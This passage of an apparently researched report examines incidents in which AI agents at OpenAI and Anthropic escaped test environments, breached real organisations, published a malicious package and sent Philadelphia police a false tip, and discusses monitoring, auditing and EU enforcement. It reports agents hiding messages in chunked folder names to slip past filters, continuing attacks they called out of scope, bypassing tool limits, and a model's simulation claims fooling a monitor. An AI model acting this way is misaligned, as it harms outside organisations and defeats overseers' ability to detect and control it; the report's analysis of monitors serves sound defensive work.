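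OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the web forum LessWrong argued that a report written under such terms should not be called independent. The terms do make it weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but they matter less for findings that embarrass the company, such as the number of agents involved.

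### Messages that look harmless one at a time

The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent over five days. A few dozen requests to create oddly named folders are easy to miss in a transcript millions of tokens long. In one of the first messages, an agent asked for an idea about a particular software bug. A reviewer who saw only that message might have taken it for a note the agent had written to itself.

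Files were even harder to recognise because the agents cut them into pieces and put each piece in a separate folder name. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files in more than a million pieces, or about 179 per file. A single piece looks like random characters, so a filter that checks each request for secrets would probably find nothing.

The pattern was much clearer in Artifactory's storage. Agents were supposed to download packages from it, but hundreds of them were creating folders in the same part of it, which held about 20 million entries. Excluding the messages, less than 5 per cent of the entries appeared to come from legitimate use, judging by a sample that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. An auditor could have seen that something was wrong without understanding any of the messages, just by counting how many supposedly separate agents were writing to one place.

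To identify the agents responsible, the auditor would also need to know which agent made each request. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents used the same login for Artifactory, so the auditor couldn't have used a log of logins to tell them apart. Giving each agent its own login would help, although agents could still steal or share logins.

By the time of the attack, a single transcript could be alarming on its own. One agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Better pattern detection would have helped in the early stages, but OpenAI could have caught the attack itself by having software read the agents' reasoning. It already monitored reasoning in some of its work, mostly when its own staff used coding agents, but much less in research tests like this one.

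Plain statements of this kind may become rarer. Another LessWrong commenter worries that "it won't be obvious from any individual transcript" that agents are coordinating. The employee who handles the alerts may be responsible for thousands of agents and see only summaries. The models that write those summaries might be too biased in favor of the agents they monitor.

### Agents under test and agents in use

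Several features of this test made the attack more likely than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and told the agents to hack software. It had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release that model. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some of them for days.

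After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when the model ran with the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also tested a Codex feature in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and they concern attacks on computer systems, so they don't show whether the same safeguards would detect agents leaving each other notes.

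The monitoring problem also applies to deployed agents. A company's coding agents may share a package store, a code repository and a ticket system, and agents can pass messages through any of them. Developers often want one agent to read what another has written, so unusual messages are harder to pick out than they were in Artifactory, where agents had no reason to write to each other.

Ordinary work can also lead an agent to look for a way around its restrictions. The earliest attempt that OpenAI describes in detail, on 8 May, came from an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access, so it tried to get them through Artifactory. The attempt failed and took place in a training run, but employees often give agents tasks with broken or blocked links.

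### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is restricting outbound connections from its research systems and adding checks, even on approved connections, for stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. It is also installing more monitoring software on its machines and setting tripwires, which raise an alert when an agent touches something it has no reason to use.

The largest change is that OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every use of a model that has access to tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

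OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the extra monitoring. In June, people received an alert, identified the cause and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false.

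Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incident led Anthropic to search its own records for unintended internet activity.

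## Anthropic's search of its own records for unintended internet activity

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It had months of transcripts but had generally reviewed only a sample of them. By the next day it had found three break-ins at real organisations but missed a fourth.

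### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude got into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the test. All six used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run such tests.

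The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and Claude did have access.

| Model | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
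| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one security company's credentials to get further into that company's systems |
| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

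Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which are hard to distinguish from the automated attacks that public servers constantly receive. PyPI's security systems did remove the malicious package within an hour, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic.

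A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained why the company hadn't noticed either. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a good way to measure common behaviour, but it can easily miss rare events. For illustration, a review of one in ten runs, chosen at random, would have a 10 per cent chance of including an incident that happened in a single run, and a 34 per cent chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

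### The incident the first search missed

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search its transcripts because there were a great many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the organisation that had studied OpenAI's incident. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. This incident had gone undiscovered for about seven months, and it also happened in an environment from the same partner.

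Compiling a full set of records for someone else revealed that Anthropic's July review had missed some runs. Anthropic had an exact count of the runs it had reviewed, but the count didn't help identify the missing ones.

### 481 million transcripts and seven bad runs

Anthropic then searched much more widely, covering roughly 481 million transcripts, and reported the results on 9 September. Anthropic says the transcripts included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. It says they also included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, reinforcement learning environments (where models train by trial and reward), and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). The list doesn't mention customers' conversations, so the search is not evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary use.

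The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The four incidents took up seven runs, which gives the following proportions:

```
9.2 million / 481 million = 1.9% of transcripts sent to the second stage
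9.2 million / 7           = 1 bad run per 1.3 million transcripts reviewed
```

The first stage therefore removed 98 per cent of the material, but bad runs were still extremely rare in what remained for the second stage. The table shows how many false alarms there would be at three hypothetical error rates, assuming that the reviewer catches all seven bad runs.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged transcripts that are real incidents |
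|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 43% |

People couldn't have done the second stage themselves. At five minutes per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 380 years of full-time work, and five minutes is far too little for a long run. The incident runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 actions. Even transcripts that researchers had singled out for close study were easy to misread. The day after publishing, Anthropic corrected a statement that the internal research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, because the model had tried several but got into only one.

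It is harder to estimate how many incidents the search missed. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of doing so. Anthropic knew about these four when it ran the search, so they were an easier test than incidents nobody had seen. The first stage looked for addresses in the transcripts, and transcripts can omit the servers that an agent's scripts contact.

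The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the effort as a policy problem, arguing that incident-reporting laws start to apply when a company knows about an incident and that few other developers could afford a search on this scale. The point about reporting laws is a good one, since a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. But the headline is wrong about the order of events, because Anthropic had identified all four incidents before the larger search began. The January incident came to light because someone checked which transcripts the July search had left out. Other developers could copy that check, which takes much less work than reading 9.2 million transcripts.

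### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. They were of three kinds:

- Cyber classifiers, which come with Claude Fable 5 and other released models and block requests and actions that look like hacking.
- Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs.
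- An offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch sabotage, but also unusually reckless behaviour.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
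| Offline monitor, with the reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | No figure | Incident probably missed |

The cyber classifiers have the best results, but they wouldn't have been usable here. They detect hacking, which the models were supposed to be doing, and one flagged turn ends the session. Anthropic found that many flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, so the classifiers would have stopped the test as well as the incident.

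Auto mode missed most of the internal model's attack, possibly because the run looked like a normal exercise and auto mode has instructions to allow those. When auto mode blocked Mythos 5, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way and was blocked again.

The offline monitor's result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying. Throughout the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this as true, classified the actions as harming nobody, and flagged only about 1 per cent of them. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

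The transcript contained evidence throughout that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each tool result separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1 per cent of its actions. At one point it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

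Anthropic also made a mistake similar to the monitor's. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, largely because Claude kept referring to a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in whichever way let it continue.

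Monitors should not ignore reasoning, because it can also reveal harm. In the internal research model's incident, the tool calls and their results gave the monitor no grounds for an alarm. The monitor flagged the incident only because the model had realised it was causing harm and had written this in its reasoning. An auditor could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raised an alarm. On these figures, that would have caught all three incidents, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor harder to persuade and has added another classifier aimed at incidents like these.

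Anthropic has also built a monitor for test environments. Anthropic says it watches for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape the environment. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The September assessment states that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. But Anthropic built it after finding the first three, so catching those is the minimum to expect of it.

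All these results come from runs in which something went wrong. A monitor that flagged half of all actions in every run would score just as well on them but would be useless for searching 481 million transcripts.

### What a record of connections would have added

The Mythos 5 case depended on whether the model's traffic was reaching the real internet. This is hard to tell from a transcript, because a test environment may contain a simulated version of PyPI under the same name, and web addresses also appear in documents the model reads. This helps explain why a scan for addresses selected millions of transcripts that turned out to be harmless.

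A recorder placed where traffic leaves the test environment would have shown directly whether a model had connected to the real PyPI or a simulated one, because only connections to the real one leave the environment. The record would not depend on what the model believed or wrote.

This also removes most of the base-rate problem. A sealed test should make no outside connections except to the model itself, so a simple rule can flag any other connection without judging whether it looks suspicious. The first such connection would have revealed the misconfiguration, possibly before Claude attacked anyone. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before the tests began and reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

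Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow rules along these lines:

- A cybersecurity test should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers should check that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other targets when the intended one is unreachable.
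- A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity while the test runs, and end the test if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic says it follows the same rules. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. When it checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

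A list of connections wouldn't show what Claude took from a company's server or why, and it is much less useful when a test is meant to have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Mythos 5 and deliberately connected to the internet. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Flagging every outside connection would not have helped find those nine, because outside connections were allowed in all 43. The institute no longer gives such tests internet access by default.

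### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a less severe group of cases, from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. They fell into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
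- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool, which normally opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police issued their own statement.

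According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the form incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

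Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't cover forms in general. Any list of forbidden actions can have gaps like this, especially when an agent makes up its own tasks on pages nobody has checked.

The tip is dated 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and that its officials met Anthropic's representatives.

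The September search covered many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and Anthropic published the results four weeks before it contacted the police. Either the search didn't include this test, or Anthropic didn't consider the tip comparable to a break-in. The second is reasonable by Anthropic's standard of severity, but a police department that receives invented evidence about a murder may judge severity differently.

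Better network records probably wouldn't have exposed the tip. The model was supposed to visit random websites, so a connection to a police site wouldn't have stood out, and someone would have had to read the form to find the tip. Preventing the submission would have been easier than finding it later, since a gateway that let Claude read pages but not submit anything would probably have blocked it.

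In the link-shortening cases, however, a record of connections could have helped. A log of the addresses Claude requested would contain only the short links, but if the tool followed those links, a record of its connections would also contain the sites they led to.

### Cutting off live internet access

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but not for the products that customers use. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's condition for restoring access: confirmation that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) and Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also report the decision.

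The August rules had already made isolation the default for cybersecurity tests, but the October cases that Anthropic described in detail came from ordinary work. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, lists the tasks as web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

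Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. PyTorchKR notes that Anthropic also recognises that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it doesn't want to rely on clear instructions alone.

An experiment in the September assessment supports that caution. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run from points near harmful actions and inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The model was already partway through an attack in these replays, so they don't show how well the same limits would work if they were in the prompt from the start. But a run can last more than a thousand turns,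 and three were enough to weaken the message's effect considerably.

The cut-off also removes the conditions that Anthropic most needs to test. In September, Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet, which tests without access to it can't establish.

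## Auditing an agent's data practices, and who is able to do it

OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records for break-ins, but people who use agents more often want to know whether an agent handles their data as its supplier's privacy policy promises. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that checks this while the agent is working. The tool runs on the user's own computer, alongside an agent built with a common framework such as Microsoft's AutoGen.

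### Turning a privacy policy into rules

1. Four language models each read the privacy policy and turn it into a list of entries. An entry has five parts: a type of data, whether the company collects it directly or indirectly, the purpose, who else may receive it, and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps the entries that at least three of the models found.
2. While the agent works, AudAgent captures the messages between the agent's software, the model and any outside tools. Presidio, a free Microsoft program that runs locally, searches the text for personal data.
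3. AudAgent describes each item that Presidio finds, using the same five parts.
4. It compares this description with the entries from the policy. A policy may mention only "contact information", so AudAgent has a stored list of the narrower types, such as email addresses, that each broad term covers.
5. A page in the user's browser shows the exchanges as a diagram, with violations in red. AudAgent can also block a message that breaks a rule.

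The agent platform AutoGPT states in its policy that it collects email addresses directly from users to provide its services, and may disclose them through Google Workspace. Zheng, Chen and Hu assume for illustration that it keeps the addresses for 30 days. Suppose a user types an email address into a prompt and asks the agent to send a welcome message. The agent passes the address to Gmail, then puts it into a web search.

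| | Policy allows | Message through Gmail | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Email address | Email address | Email address |
| Collection | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Purpose | Relevant to the task | Relevant | Relevant |
| Recipient | Google Workspace | Gmail, part of Google Workspace | A search service |
| Time kept | Up to 30 days | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Verdict | | Complies | Violation |

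The search fails only because of its recipient. The purpose check is much weaker, because AudAgent counts an item as relevant if it appears again later in the task. An agent can therefore make an unneeded detail count as relevant just by sending it to someone. The time check covers only how long the item keeps appearing in the agent's exchanges, so it can't show whether the supplier deletes its copy after 30 days.

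The vote in the first step reduces the risk that one model misreads the policy. If each of M models judges an entry correctly with probability a, and m of them include it, the probability that it belongs in the list is:

```
P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − a) / a)^(2m − M))
```

With four models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, three votes give a confidence of 1 / (1 + 0.25²), or 94 per cent. The formula assumes that the models err independently, which Zheng, Chen and Hu acknowledge is an idealisation. They estimate the models' accuracy at 0.82 to 0.98 by comparing each model with the result of the vote, so a mistake shared by most of the models would count as correct.

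### What the tests found

In one test, an AutoGen agent with a Claude model had to find more contact details for a man called Bob. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data, but the researchers had added their own rule against giving certain personal email addresses to outside tools. The agent put Bob's email address into a web search, and AudAgent marked the message in red.

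The researchers also tested how four agents, built on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, handled US Social Security numbers. The user asked each agent to check whether their number had leaked by searching the web for it, and to save the number to a file. All four refused to put the number into a web search. The researchers then disguised the search tool as one that saves files. The Claude and Gemini agents used it without warning the user, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. AudAgent blocked the attempts using a built-in rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers.

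In both tests, the agents broke rules the researchers had written, not a company's published policy. None of the four companies' policies specifically protects Social Security numbers. It is also hard to blame an agent for using a tool described as saving files when its user has asked it to save something. A rule against every use of Social Security numbers would stop an agent from filling in a tax return.

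AudAgent misses a lot of personal data. The researchers tried it on 100 prompts from one collection and 100 text samples from another:

| Test material | Share of personal data found | Share of detections that were right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo prompts | 75% | 86% | 0.80 |
| Presidio-research samples | 52% | 64% | 0.57 |

Zheng, Chen and Hu prove that AudAgent is right whenever it reports that an agent complied, but the proof assumes that it detects every piece of sensitive data. At these detection rates, a diagram with no red is weak evidence that the agent behaved well. Presidio would probably miss the remark about couples counselling, as would a gateway's filter for secrets.

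The monitoring itself is quick. It added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to tasks that took 1.9 to 3.9 seconds without it, plus about 3.7 seconds to start up. DeepSeek's agent has no figure because it couldn't reach the search tool.

The larger limitation is that AudAgent cannot observe what happens on a provider's servers. Zheng, Chen and Hu assume that the agent's control software runs on the user's device, so the tool cannot audit an agent that runs in the provider's cloud. They also assume that the model's provider and the outside tools are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they may read whatever they receive but otherwise behave as expected. But a privacy policy is largely a promise about what a company does with data on its own servers. If a provider passed a user's prompts on to an advertiser, AudAgent could not detect it.

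It can even be unclear which policy to check. AutoGen has no privacy policy of its own, and the agent OpenClaw's policy refers users to the policies of the companies whose models they choose.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Only someone with access to a supplier's servers can check what happens on them, and that person may depend on the supplier in several ways. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every audit of an agent publish three grades, each from 0 to 3. Its definition of "auditor" includes a supplier's own staff and AI agents that check other agents.

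| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | What evidence the audit uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that the supplier controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the supplier pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records in a log that an outside witness can vouch for |
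| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No model; fixed-rule checks that others can repeat | Records from secure hardware that certifies which program ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who relied on the agent's own account would therefore get 0.

The grade for shared AI matters because two reviewers with the same model tend to miss the same things. If the mistakes of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent reviewers:

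```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of 0.44 between them. If the four models that read policies for AudAgent are equally correlated, they are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models, and three matching votes provide less than the 94 per cent confidence calculated above.

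By these standards, Anthropic's search of its own transcripts would score at most 1 in each column, because Claude reviewed the transcripts and Anthropic controlled the logs. METR's study of OpenAI's transcripts would score higher on who controls the auditor, but no higher on evidence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report no trial of the protocol on a real agent. A company that provides verification services applied it to its own published records and gave itself a grade of 2 for both control and evidence. The company acknowledged that a self-assessment earns only a grade of 0 for control.

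Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well different audits would work, using values they chose. An in-house team that used the agent's model family and the supplier's logs would find and report 5.9 per cent of faults in two categories, and none in the other two. The 5.9 per cent figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent under other plausible values. The zero is easier to accept for the category in which an operator rewrites the log, because nobody could detect that from the rewritten log alone.

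The overall grade can also be misleading. In the same calculations, an in-house team with completely different AI and the best evidence found at least 51.6 per cent of faults in every category, while an audit graded 2 in all three columns found only 45.8 per cent in its worst category. The in-house audit still gets an overall grade of 1, so a reader needs all three grades to compare the two.

### Authentic records with parts missing

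Grade 2 evidence depends on an append-only log, to which the supplier can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving a sign. The software signs each entry and combines the entries' hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. For a log with four entries:

```
top hash = H( H( H(e1), H(e2) ), H( H(e3), H(e4) ) )
```

Changing any entry changes the top hash. Once an outside witness has stored that hash, the supplier can't alter or delete an entry unnoticed. To confirm that entry e3 is in the log, an auditor needs only the entry, the hash of e4 and the combined hash of e1 and e2. A similar check shows whether a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one.

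These checks prove that the entries haven't changed since the supplier committed to them, but not that the entries were true or that they cover everything the agent did. An agent's software could send ten messages, log nine and sign all nine entries correctly. The secure hardware in grade 3 makes it harder to invent entries, but the program it certifies may still record only part of what happens.

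Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. The verification company that graded itself keeps hashes of what it finds at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the contents. In 74 cases, the software stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A signed hash of such a page is authentic but covers only the part the software read.

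Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a statement of scope that covers whether the observation finished, what set it was drawn from, and what the auditor left out and why. Such a statement might have helped with Anthropic's July search, which left out a set of transcripts, an omission no one noticed until August. But if the supplier writes the statement, someone still has to check it.

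### Comparing the log with a separate network record

An auditor can check an agent's data practices by comparing its log with a network record that the supplier doesn't control. There seems to be no published test of this on agents, so the following example is only a sketch. Suppose a booking agent runs on a laptop, and an outside auditor records the laptop's traffic at the network gateway.

| Time | Auditor's recorder | Agent's log | What the auditor learns |
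|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Model provider, 40 kB sent | Model request | The records match |
| 10:02:19 | Clinic, 3 kB sent | Form submitted, 2 kB | The records match |
| 10:02:20 | Advertising company, 1 kB sent | No entry | The log omits a connection |
| 10:02:45 | Clinic, 900 kB sent | Form submitted, 2 kB | The log omits most of the data |
| 10:03:02 | No entry | Web search | The provider may have run the search |

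The auditor can find these gaps from destinations, times and sizes, without decrypting anything. An omission may be innocent. For example, a script on the clinic's page could have sent the data to the advertising company. But the auditor now knows that the log is incomplete and which connection to ask about.

The comparison is best at finding whole connections missing from the log. Programs often send many requests over one connection, so a log could omit a short message to the model's provider without changing the total size enough to attract attention. To find that message, the auditor would have to read the contents of the traffic, either through TLS interception or through a delayed release of keys, as in TLS-RaR.

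As in a TLS-RaR audit, the recorder must cover every route out of the machine, such as a phone's connection. If the agent runs in the provider's cloud, only the provider could allow such a recorder, though a regulator might demand one.

### The record-keeping duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to build in the ability to record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are for identifying risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and monitoring how it operates in use.

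This duty doesn't apply yet, because an amendment postponed it a few days before it was due to start on 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for AI in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Ghanem and Al-Bander give 2 August 2028 for the other main group, AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that books a skin check probably wouldn't.

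Even when it applies, Article 12 will fall short of what an auditor needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it doesn't require tamper-evident logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't even satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. None of the purposes listed in Article 12 clearly requires a record of everything an agent sends.

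Logs also have to be kept long enough to be useful. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives six months as the minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system. Anthropic took longer than that, about seven months, to discover its January incident.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers of the most powerful models have separate duties under the Act to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release.

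*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wants to know, among other things, whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

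*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. In early December it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts some research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the current wording excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Zhang (2026), in an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, writes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they go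 on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. On this reading, the Act doesn't cover a model that escapes from a test before its release.

The Commission replies that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. A company would then have to assess the risk of a test going wrong before running the test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

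The exemption is easiest to claim for OpenAI's internal research model, which ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was never meant for release. It is harder to claim for a model that was already on sale at the time of the test. The word "sole" could also matter if a company used an internal model for both research and ordinary work.

According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages.

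An AI Office investigation would earn the top grade for who controls the auditor, because the Office can demand access by law. But a company's written answers are grade 0 evidence, and its ordinary logs are grade 1. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, even a regulator's auditor that uses completely different AI fails to detect rewritten logs when they are its only evidence. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can get access to models and run its own evaluations, but the Commission must give it the political backing, money and technical expertise to do so.
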